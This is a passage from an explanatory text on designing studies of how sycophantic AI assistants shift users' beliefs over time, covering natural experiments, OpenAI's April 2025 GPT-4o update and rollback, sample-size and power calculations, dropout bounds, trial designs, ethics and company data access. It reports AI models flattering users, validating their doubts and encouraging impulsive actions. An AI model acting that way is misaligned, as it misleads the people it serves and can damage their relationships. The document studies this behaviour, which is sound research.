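The platform was changing while these trials ran. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. They were criticizing another trial from the same project, in which Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some users a feed in chronological order. Guess and colleagues reported that the ordinary, algorithmic feed contained 40.9% less content from untrustworthy sources than the chronological one, but did not mention the emergency changes, which affected only the algorithmic feed.

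Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy news fell by about 24% as a share of news views after the election. Readers who assumed the trial's results applied to Facebook's usual algorithm could therefore have been misled. Guess and colleagues had already cautioned that results might have been different "if a different content ranking system were used". This answers part of the criticism, but readers couldn't tell from a general caution that the system did change during the trial.

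The change probably doesn't account for the whole result. During the trial, the algorithmic feed had 0.591 times the chronological feed's share of untrustworthy content. If the emergency changes were in force throughout and caused the entire 24% fall, then without them the algorithmic feed would have had 0.591 / 0.76 = 0.78 times the chronological feed's share, still about 22% less. This estimate is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and an election may itself change what people post.

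The criticism applies less directly to the other trials. In the study by Nyhan and colleagues, both groups used the algorithmic feed, so the emergency changes did not favour either group. The changes may still have made the feed milder than usual and so reduced the effect of seeing less like-minded content. The deactivation trial ended the day after the election, before most of the period that Bagchi and colleagues question. The lesson for AI research is to record which model version each participant used each day.

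### When events change the exposure

A *natural experiment* uses an event outside the researchers' control that changes exposure for some people but not others. Such events can affect whole towns and last for years, so they can reveal effects that would not show up in an experiment that takes a service away for a few weeks.

Fox News began broadcasting in 1996, and cable companies added it in some towns years before others. In 2007, the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan compared towns that had the channel by the 2000 presidential election with similar towns that did not. Their method, known as *difference-in-differences*, subtracts one change from another:

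effect = change in towns with Fox − change in towns without Fox

For example, if the Republican share of the vote rises by 6.5 percentage points in the first group and by 6.0 in the second, the estimated effect is 0.5 points. DellaVigna and Kaplan found effects of 0.4 to 0.7 points. These estimates reflect up to four years of exposure and include the effect on people who heard Fox's arguments from a neighbour. A study that pays people to watch for a month can't measure either of these.

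The calculation assumes that both groups of towns would have changed equally without Fox. Nobody can observe this, but researchers can check whether the groups followed similar trends beforehand. When DellaVigna and Kaplan compared towns with similar populations and cable systems, they found no sign that Fox had first reached towns already moving towards the Republicans.

This assumption was in doubt in a later dispute about *16 and Pregnant*, a reality series about teenage mothers that MTV launched across the United States in June 2009. Melissa Kearney and Phillip Levine reported in 2015 that the series had reduced teenage births by 4.3% over the following year and a half. Every region got the programme at the same time, so Kearney and Levine could not compare places with and without it. Instead, they compared regions by how popular MTV had been before the launch, and found that teenage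 births fell faster where it had been more popular.

David Jaeger, Theodore Joyce and Robert Kaestner reanalysed the data and argued that these regions had been on different paths regardless of the programme. The effect disappeared when they allowed birth trends to differ with a region's ethnic composition or unemployment rate. They also ran a *placebo test*, which applies the same analysis to a period when the true effect must be zero, and found an "effect" before the programme had aired. Kearney and Levine stood by their result and disputed the test's relevance.

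The placebo result is a serious problem for the original estimate, because a programme can't reduce births before anyone has seen it. But the result doesn't prove that the programme had no effect. Researchers can learn much less from a single national launch than from a channel that arrives in different towns at different times.

### Updates, outages and bans

The best-known sudden change in AI sycophancy came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it praised almost anything they wrote. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it on 28 April. The company acknowledged that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The episode resembles the MTV launch because the update abruptly increased users' exposure to sycophancy for reasons unrelated to any one user's life.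 The rollback then reduced that exposure.

The four-day change was probably too brief to show a slow shift in beliefs. If it doubled a daily nudge of 0.01 standard deviations, it would have added at most 0.04 standard deviations to the shift, of which between 0.01 and 0.03 would have remained three weeks later. Researchers could have detected even 0.03 only if an enormous survey was already under way, since they can't go back and ask people what they believed that week.

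Researchers can still use donated chat histories from April 2025 to check how much more validation users received, whether they wrote more or returned sooner, and whether they described other people more harshly. If users returned more often while the change was live and less often after the rollback, that would support the idea that validation influences people partly by bringing them back.

Almost all ChatGPT users got the update at about the same time, so researchers would have to compare heavy users with light ones, or ChatGPT users with Claude or Gemini users. These groups may already have been changing at different rates, as the MTV regions apparently were. A placebo test on the weeks before 25 April would help show whether they were. Publicity is another problem, because jokes and news stories about the flattering model spread within days. Some people may have opened ChatGPT just to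 see it, and others may have become more suspicious of its praise.

OpenAI made a longer-lasting change in August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the standard model. After protests, it restored GPT-4o for paying users within days. The first days after the switch are the most useful for comparison, because the people who later returned to GPT-4o were those who missed it most. Any difference between them and other users could reflect their attachment as much as the model's behaviour.

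Outages are attractive for research because their timing doesn't depend on most users' moods or relationships. But they usually last only hours, and someone who can't reach ChatGPT can open another assistant. Outages could show how people cope without immediate help, for instance whether they message a friend instead, but missing a few nudges would have no visible effect on a belief that took months to form.

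A national ban can last longer. Italy's data protection authority had ChatGPT blocked for about four weeks in April 2023, while it remained available in neighbouring countries. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared software developers in Italy with those elsewhere in Europe. The Italians' output on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Italians also made more use of tools that bypass censorship. A study of beliefs would face the same evasion, and the people who evaded the ban were probably those who relied on ChatGPT most. Researchers would also need surveys of Italians from before the ban, when far fewer people used AI for personal advice than do now.

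A gradual release would be more useful than any of these events. When a company introduces a new model or a memory feature, it can choose at random which accounts receive it first, which makes the launch a randomized trial. OpenAI tested the April update on a small group of users before releasing it, and they seemed to like it. To look for slow effects, a company would have to keep some accounts on the old version for several months and ask both groups about more than whether they liked the answers.

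## Designing a study large and long enough

A company can compare millions of accounts, but university researchers have to recruit and pay every participant. For a comparison of two equal groups, the usual rule is

people per group = 15.7 / d²

With this many people, researchers have an 80% chance, called *power*, of getting a statistically significant result at the 5% level if the true effect is d. The rule comes from the *standard error*, the typical amount by which an estimate misses the truth by chance. For d, the standard error is about √(2/n) with n people in each group. Power of 80% requires a true effect 2.8 standard errors from zero, as Gelman and Carlin explain in *Beyond Power Calculations* (2014). Solving d = 2.8 × √(2/n) for n gives 15.7 / d².

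Three things change how many people a study needs. If researchers measure a belief at the start and it correlates at 0.7 with the final answer, adjusting for it leaves 1 − 0.7² = 51% of the variation, so they need about half as many people. If they expect 20% to drop out, they have to divide the sample size by 0.8. And if people in the control group get half the dose of nudges from other assistants, the difference between the groups is half as large, so the study needs four times as many people.

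| True effect (d) | People per group | With a baseline measure | And 20% dropout | And a control group on half the dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 392 | 200 | 250 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 800 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 3,200 | 4,000 | 16,000 |

All of this is harder in a long study. Answers given a year apart may correlate at only 0.5, in which case using the baseline measure reduces the required sample by a quarter instead of half. More people also drop out over time. Kirk and colleagues kept 91% of the people who started their four-week trial, paying them £12 an hour plus bonuses for completed weeks. If the same share left every month, only about a third would remain after a year.

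*Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?* proposes following 600 to 900 people in three groups for six months. One group would use a chatbot freely, one would use a version told to present several perspectives, and one would not get the chatbot. With 200 to 300 people in each group and a good baseline measure, the study would have 80% power only for effects of at least about 0.16 to 0.20. According to the proposal, the control group may use other AI tools. If those supplied half the dose, the full effect would have to be 0.33 to 0.40 for the same power.

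### Why small studies overstate effects

Suppose the true effect is 0.05 and a team recruits 392 people per group. The standard error is 0.07, so only estimates larger than 0.14 in either direction can be significant. The team has an 11% chance of getting a significant estimate, and about one in 28 significant estimates would point in the wrong direction. The average significant estimate would be 0.17 in size, more than three times the true effect. Gelman and Carlin call this factor the *exaggeration ratio*. It is only 1.12 at 80% power but becomes a problem when power falls below 50%.

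The main example is a survey of 2,972 people in which the first child was a girl for 56% of the most attractive parents and 48% of the other parents. Earlier research on sex ratios suggests that any true difference is well under one percentage point. Even if it were a full point, a statistically significant result from a survey of this size would overstate it eightfold on average.

Researchers take a risk when they plan a study around a published effect, because it may be an overestimate. Ibrahim and colleagues found an effect of 0.20 on dissatisfaction with social interactions, but they measured many outcomes, and this one stood out because it was significant. If the true effect is 0.10, a replication with 392 people per group would have only 29% power. Gelman and Carlin advise basing the assumed effect on evidence from outside the study. Little such evidence exists for slow effects of AI,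 so researchers should calculate the sample needed for several possible effects and report which ones their study would be too small to detect reliably.

### Learning from a null result

A non-significant result may only mean that the study was too small. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes how to show that an effect, if there is one, is too small to matter. Researchers choose the smallest effect they would care about, say 0.1 standard deviations, and then check whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −0.1 and 0.1. If the true effect is zero, a study needs 429 people per group to have an 80% chance of passing this test with bounds of ±0.2, and 1,713 per group with bounds of ±0.1.

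By this standard, the three-week trial of sycophantic AI rules out an effect of 0.2 on intellectual humility, but not 0.1. Kirk and colleagues' result for emotional health would rule out an effect of 0.1.

Choosing the bound is the hard part. Where theory offers no guidance, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that researchers have the resources to detect. That is practical but a poor standard for safety, because a team with 100 people per group would get a bound of about 0.41 and could dismiss very important effects. It is better to base the bound on the consequences of an effect. In the earlier example of a threshold for breaking off contact, a shift of 0.1 raises the share of people beyond the threshold from 2.3% to 2.9%, or about six more people in every thousand. Researchers can then debate openly whether that increase is acceptable.

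### When one group loses more people

Random assignment makes two groups alike at the start, but they may differ after people drop out. Suppose 1,000 people get a validating assistant and 1,000 get an impartial one. Nine months later, 800 people from the first group and 700 from the second still answer, and those from the first group score 0.10 standard deviations higher.

The most cautious way to handle dropout is to calculate *worst-case bounds*. Researchers give every missing person in one group the highest possible score and every missing person in the other the lowest, then do the reverse. This assumes nothing about the people who left, but on a seven-point scale the two estimates would be 3 points apart.

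The economist David Lee proposed narrower bounds in 2009. In the example, 100 additional people apparently stayed because they had the validating assistant. Nobody knows which 100, so researchers calculate the effect twice, first without that group's 100 highest scores and then without its 100 lowest. If scores follow a bell curve, this gives a range of −0.14 to 0.34. If the groups had kept 800 and 780 people, the range would be 0.04 to 0.16, so it is worth spending a lot of money to prevent unequal dropout. Lee's method assumes that validation never drives away anyone who would otherwise have stayed. This could be wrong, since Kirk and colleagues found that their friendliest model put people off. The bounds also apply only to people who would have stayed with either assistant.

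Inverse-probability weighting, which researchers also use in panel studies, gives a single estimate instead of a range. It weights each person who stayed by the inverse of their estimated chance of staying. This assumes that people who left resemble people with the same recorded history who stayed. The assumption fails if the woman breaks with her sister and stops answering surveys the next day, because nothing in her earlier answers shows why she left. Ibrahim and colleagues used a different method that rests on a similar assumption. A sensible study would report both the weighted estimate and Lee's bounds. It would also follow up with a random sample of the people who left, paying them enough to get a final answer from most of them.

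### How long is long enough

Online advertising provides the best evidence on duration, because companies have run experiments for years. In *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024) report an experiment on almost 35 million listeners to Pandora, an American internet radio service. For 21 months, randomly chosen groups heard different numbers of advertisements per hour, and the highest number was 84% above the lowest. Listening fell in the groups that heard more advertisements, and the effect took 12 to 15 months to level off. By then it was about three times as large as a one-month experiment would have found.

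This shows that a small repeated annoyance can have a slowly growing effect on behaviour, but not that any one person's attitude kept shifting. About 40% of the decline came from people who stopped listening entirely, and departures add up even if the remaining listeners are no more annoyed than before. Some outcomes also stabilise sooner than others. In a second Pandora trial, described in *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues*, listening took more than a year to stabilise, but the number of paid subscriptions took less than six months.

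A long trial has to separate the effect of past exposure from the effect of current exposure. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes two ways Google does this when it studies whether people learn to ignore search advertisements. One is a washout, in which both groups get the same treatment at the end. The other compares a group that has had the new version for months with a group, newly selected each day, that gets it for that day only. Both groups see the same thing on the day they are compared, so only their past exposure differs. Users' responses approached a new level along an exponential curve, the shape the retention model predicts.

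### Four designs

A *staggered trial* applies the same logic to recruited participants. Some people start using the validating assistant immediately and others start months later, and researchers compare the two groups while both are using it. Neurologists use this design, which they call a *delayed-start* trial, to test whether a drug slows Parkinson's disease or only relieves its symptoms. The results can be ambiguous. In a large trial of rasagiline published in 2009, patients who started early kept an advantage at the lower dose but not at the higher one.

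In a *micro-randomised trial*, researchers randomise single responses instead of people. Researchers developed the design for health apps, and *Sample Size Calculations for Micro-randomized Trials in mHealth* (2015) explains how many participants are needed to detect an immediate effect. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (Qian, Walton and colleagues, 2021) describes one such trial, HeartSteps. Five times a day for 42 days, an app randomly either suggested physical activity or made no suggestion, and the researchers counted the person's steps over the next half hour.

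An AI version could randomise whether each reply to the woman's complaints about her sister sympathises or asks how her sister sees it. If 100 people each had 90 such occasions, the study would have 9,000 randomised replies, enough to detect an immediate effect of about 0.06 times the usual standard deviation of a person's answers. Detecting an effect of 0.01 standard deviations would take about 3,500 people.

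This design can measure the effect of a single nudge but not the cumulative effect of many, because of *carry-over*. Whatever the woman has retained from earlier sympathy affects her answers after both kinds of reply, so it cancels out of the comparison. Qian and colleagues point out that the estimate is an average over everything the person received before, and would change if the app sent suggestions more often. Comparing people who happened to receive many validating replies with people who received few would not solve this, because their histories barely differ. If a coin toss decides each of 90 replies, about 95% of people will get between 36 and 54 validating ones. To compare whole histories, researchers should randomise people once at the start, for instance to validation on 20% or 80% of occasions. They can still randomise individual replies within each group.

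In an *encouragement design*, researchers randomly invite some users to change a setting, such as switching to a less agreeable style, and leave the choice to them. The calculation is

effect of switching = effect of the invitation on beliefs / effect of the invitation on switching

If 40% of invited users switch and 10% of the others do, and the invitation changes beliefs by 0.03, the effect of switching is 0.03 / (0.40 − 0.10) = 0.10. The economists Joshua Angrist and Guido Imbens and the statistician Donald Rubin set out the assumptions behind this calculation in 1996. The invitation must affect beliefs only by getting people to switch, and it must not make anyone less likely to switch. The estimate applies only to people who switched because of the invitation. An email warning that assistants flatter their users would break the first assumption, since reading it might make people sceptical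 even if they didn't switch. In this example, the design needs about 17,400 people per group. Goli and colleagues used the same kind of calculation because Pandora could not always sell the planned advertisements, so listeners heard fewer than the researchers had assigned.

In a *holdout*, a provider withholds a feature from a small random share of users for years. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2024) uses one that Facebook has run since 2013, in which 0.5% of users see almost no ads. Facebook assigns people when they open an account, so researchers can compare groups whose exposure has differed from the first day. In 2022, the researchers offered 53,166 users money to give up Facebook for a month. The median user wanted $31.95 in the group with almost no ads and $31.04 in the group with ads. The confidence interval for the difference excludes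 a loss from ads of more than $3.06, roughly a tenth of the value users placed on Facebook.

That null result is informative, but the survey reached only people who still used Facebook, so it missed anyone whom advertisements had driven away. This problem would be worse for AI if the people an assistant harmed were the ones who stopped using it. An AI company would have to contact former users as well.

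| Design | What it can show | Main weakness | Cost | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staggered trial with a washout | Whether long exposure does more than recent exposure, and how much remains afterwards | Many people leave over a year | High | A well-funded team with its own version of an assistant |
| Micro-randomised trial | The immediate effect of one reply, and when it is largest | Carry-over hides accumulation | Moderate | A team with its own chat app |
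| Encouragement design | The effect of a change that users choose to make | Few people respond to the invitation | Low per person, but needs many people | Anyone who can contact users |
| Provider holdout | Very small effects over several years | Outsiders depend on the company | Low for the company | Only the company |

### A 12-month study of validation and beliefs

A staggered trial is the best choice for researchers outside a company who want to test whether the effects of nudges accumulate. The following plan is one way to run it.

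The participants already use an assistant for personal advice. The researchers give them free access to a study assistant and let them talk to it as much as they like. The assistant has two versions that run on the same underlying model, which stays unchanged all year. The *ordinary* version validates users about as often as popular assistants do, and the *impartial* version works like the neutral AI in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues. Before the study starts and every week during it, the researchers check that the two versions differ clearly in how often they validate users.

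| Group | Months 1–6 | Months 7–9 | Months 10–12 (washout) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long exposure | Ordinary | Ordinary | Impartial |
| Late start | Impartial | Ordinary | Impartial |
| Comparison | Impartial | Impartial | Impartial |

At the start, each participant names someone, such as a sister, with whom they have a recurring disagreement. Participants rate six statements about that person and the dispute. Researchers score later ratings by how far they have moved towards the side the participant started on, so that opposite changes don't cancel out. The secondary outcomes are the participant's certainty, their preferred adviser and the number of days they have contact with the named person. Where possible, the named person also answers a few questions.

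There are 16 short surveys: two before the study, one after the first conversation, one after a week and one at the end of each month. A random tenth of each group skips most of them, to test whether answering so often changes people.

The main comparison is between the long exposure and late start groups at the end of month 9, when both have had the ordinary assistant for at least three months. The next table shows two possibilities under the retention model. In both, the nudge is chosen so that three months of exposure produce a shift of 0.10. The figures are differences from the comparison group in standard deviations.

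| | Retention 0.95 | Retention 0.995 |
|---|---|---|
| Long exposure, month 9 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Late start, month 9 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Long exposure, month 12 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Late start, month 12 | 0.00 | 0.06 |

The smallest gap worth detecting between these two groups is set at 0.10, and an equivalence test for a gap that size needs 1,713 people per group. If participants have a quarter of their personal conversations with other assistants, a gap of 0.10 shrinks to 0.075, and the test needs 3,045 per group. Adjusting for baseline scores that correlate at 0.7 with final scores lowers that to 1,553. Allowing for 40% dropout by month 9 raises it to about 2,600 per group, or 7,800 across three groups. At $12 an hour, the median rate that Ibrahim and colleagues paid, plus a $50 bonus for finishing, payments to participants would come to at most $640,000. Computing and staff would cost extra.

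The researchers preregister the analysis. They compare the groups as assigned, adjusting for participants' first answers but not for how much participants talked to the assistant. They weight for dropout and also report Lee's bounds.

The result would count against accumulation if the long-exposure and late-start groups both differed from the comparison group, but the 90% interval for the gap between the two lay entirely within ±0.075. Nine months of validation would then have had about the same effect as three. If the difference from the comparison group also disappeared after the washout, the effect would depend on recent conversations. If all three groups gave the same answers, there would be no sign of an effect that could accumulate.

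With a retention of 0.99, the gap in month 9 would be about 0.06 before allowing for other assistants, and the trial would usually miss a gap that small. An effect that builds up over two weeks and then stops growing would leave no gap in month 9, so only the early surveys could reveal it, by comparing the long-exposure group with everyone else.

### Is it right to assign people to sycophancy?

Cheng and colleagues found that people were less willing to repair a real conflict after one sycophantic conversation than after a critical one. A year of sycophantic conversations might end someone's relationship, and explaining the study afterward would not restore it. Participants can't give fully informed consent without learning what the researchers expect, which could change the result. The woman's sister also bears part of the risk, though she hasn't consented to the study.

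However, millions of people already receive this treatment from commercial products, and nobody is measuring its effects on them. A trial that gives participants roughly what they would have used anyway adds little risk, and some of them get an assistant that may be better for them. This is a good argument for the plan above, in which the researchers only reduce validation below its ordinary level, but it doesn't justify giving people a deliberately more sycophantic model for a year. Ruling out that model makes the contrast between the groups smaller, and halving the contrast quadruples the sample size needed. Researchers can still tell participants that the assistant's style may vary and that the study concerns its influence on their relationships, without revealing which version they have.

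Kirk and colleagues gave participants a button in every conversation for reporting harm, weekly debriefs, and a full explanation with further resources at the end. Participants used the button only to report technical problems. This is reassuring about sudden distress, but someone whose opinion of their sister slowly worsens is unlikely to notice anything to report.

An independent committee should therefore watch the results and be able to stop the trial. Frequent checks raise the risk of false alarms. If researchers test for a difference five times at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%, so each check needs a stricter threshold. Trials that stop early because of a striking result also tend to exaggerate the effect, and stopping this one early would lose the later months it is meant to study. The committee could reasonably stop the trial for serious events,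 such as psychiatric crises or a clear excess of broken relationships in one group, and ignore early changes in ordinary belief scores. Even then, it could miss rare harms. If none of 2,600 people had a crisis, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 870.

### Who gets to see the data

Providers could answer many of these questions better than anyone else. Detecting an effect of 0.02 takes about 39,000 people per group. That is more than most universities can recruit, but a tiny fraction of a popular assistant's users.

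But providers have an interest in the answer. Four of the seven researchers on the Facebook study worked for Meta, and a fifth did so during the research. Goli and colleagues agreed with Pandora's management to publish their findings "without discussing policy implications for the company". For confidentiality, they reported listening hours only relative to the control group. A company can therefore influence which questions researchers ask and what readers learn from the answers, though none of this shows that the results are wrong.

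Companies have reasons to limit access. Conversations with an assistant are more intimate than listening records, users did not write them for researchers, and a leak could do more harm than the study prevents. Outsiders may also misread data from a system that changes every few weeks. These concerns justify keeping the text on the company's servers, but not letting the company control the conclusions. Outside researchers could publish their analysis plan, run it on those servers and take away only totals, under a contract that lets them publish whatever they find.

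Meta's 2020 election project came close to this, since the academics had final control over the papers' content. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, still called it "independence by permission" in 2023, because the academics relied on Meta to explain what data existed. An outside auditor of an AI company would need to see the list of experiments and model changes as well as the results. Otherwise the company could run ten holdouts and invite researchers to study only the one that looked harmless.
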